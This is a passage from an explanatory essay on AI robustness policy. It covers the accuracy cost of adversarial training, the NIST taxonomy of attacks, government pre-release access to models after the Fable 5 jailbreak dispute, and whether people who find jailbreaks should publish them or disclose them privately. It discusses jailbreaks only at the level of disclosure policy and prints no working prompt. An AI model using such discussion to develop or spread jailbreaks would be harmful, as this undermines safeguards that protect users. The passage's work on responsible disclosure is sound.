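By Raff and colleagues' formula, a model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks on 1% of its inputs can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for robustness. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy by more than that, and the formula leaves out the expense of the training. They conclude that most companies should not build robust models and should reduce the risk in other ways. But if a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss rises to nearly 48 points. A bank facing organised fraud and a shop sorting its product photographs could therefore reach opposite conclusions under the same law.

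In the United States, the taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life when the attack occurs. It gives regulators and developers a shared vocabulary, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum level of resistance to attack.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up another voluntary arrangement that lets developers give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Kessler called it the current framework and said companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow it. That makes the arrangement less voluntary than it looks, and developers still can't tell in advance what result would satisfy the government.

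The legal basis for those tools is uncertain. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that someone who prompts Fable 5 receives only an answer, never the model's weights or code, and that export rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. A letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) accepts that the security concerns may have been real but warns that opaque and unpredictable standards can do harm.

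### Publishing or withholding a jailbreak

A person who finds a new jailbreak has to decide whom to tell. Software security researchers have a long tradition of telling the developer first and publishing after the flaw is fixed. Anthropic endorses that tradition for software flaws because, it argues, defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what to fix.

Publishing attacks lets outsiders check a developer's claims. During the Fable 5 dispute, the public had to choose between officials who called the jailbreak dangerous and a company that called it minor. Had the details been public, independent researchers could have run the same requests on other models. Published attacks have also exposed many weak defences that had passed their developers' own tests. A developer who knows publication is coming also has a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

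The case for withholding details is stronger for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. Developers can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but they can rarely remove the tendency that a jailbreak exploits. The same jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, including open ones, so one company's fix doesn't make publication safe for the rest. And many jailbreaks are only text, which anyone can copy without understanding it.

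Researchers can get much of the benefit of publication by describing how an attack works and how often it succeeds, while leaving out the working prompt. They can give the prompt to the affected developers and to an independent evaluator, who can check the claim. Withholding the prompt is less effective for a jailbreak as simple as the one Amazon reported, because a description of the method gives an attacker most of what they need.

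Anthropic now invites researchers to report possible hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes. Private reports protect users only if the developer acts on them, so researchers need somewhere else to go when it doesn't. They could go to the government, but the events of June may discourage them. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, whom Nolan quotes, warned that the directive could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. A company that expects a report to bring a 90-minute ultimatum has a reason to look less hard for jailbreaks, or not to disclose those it finds.
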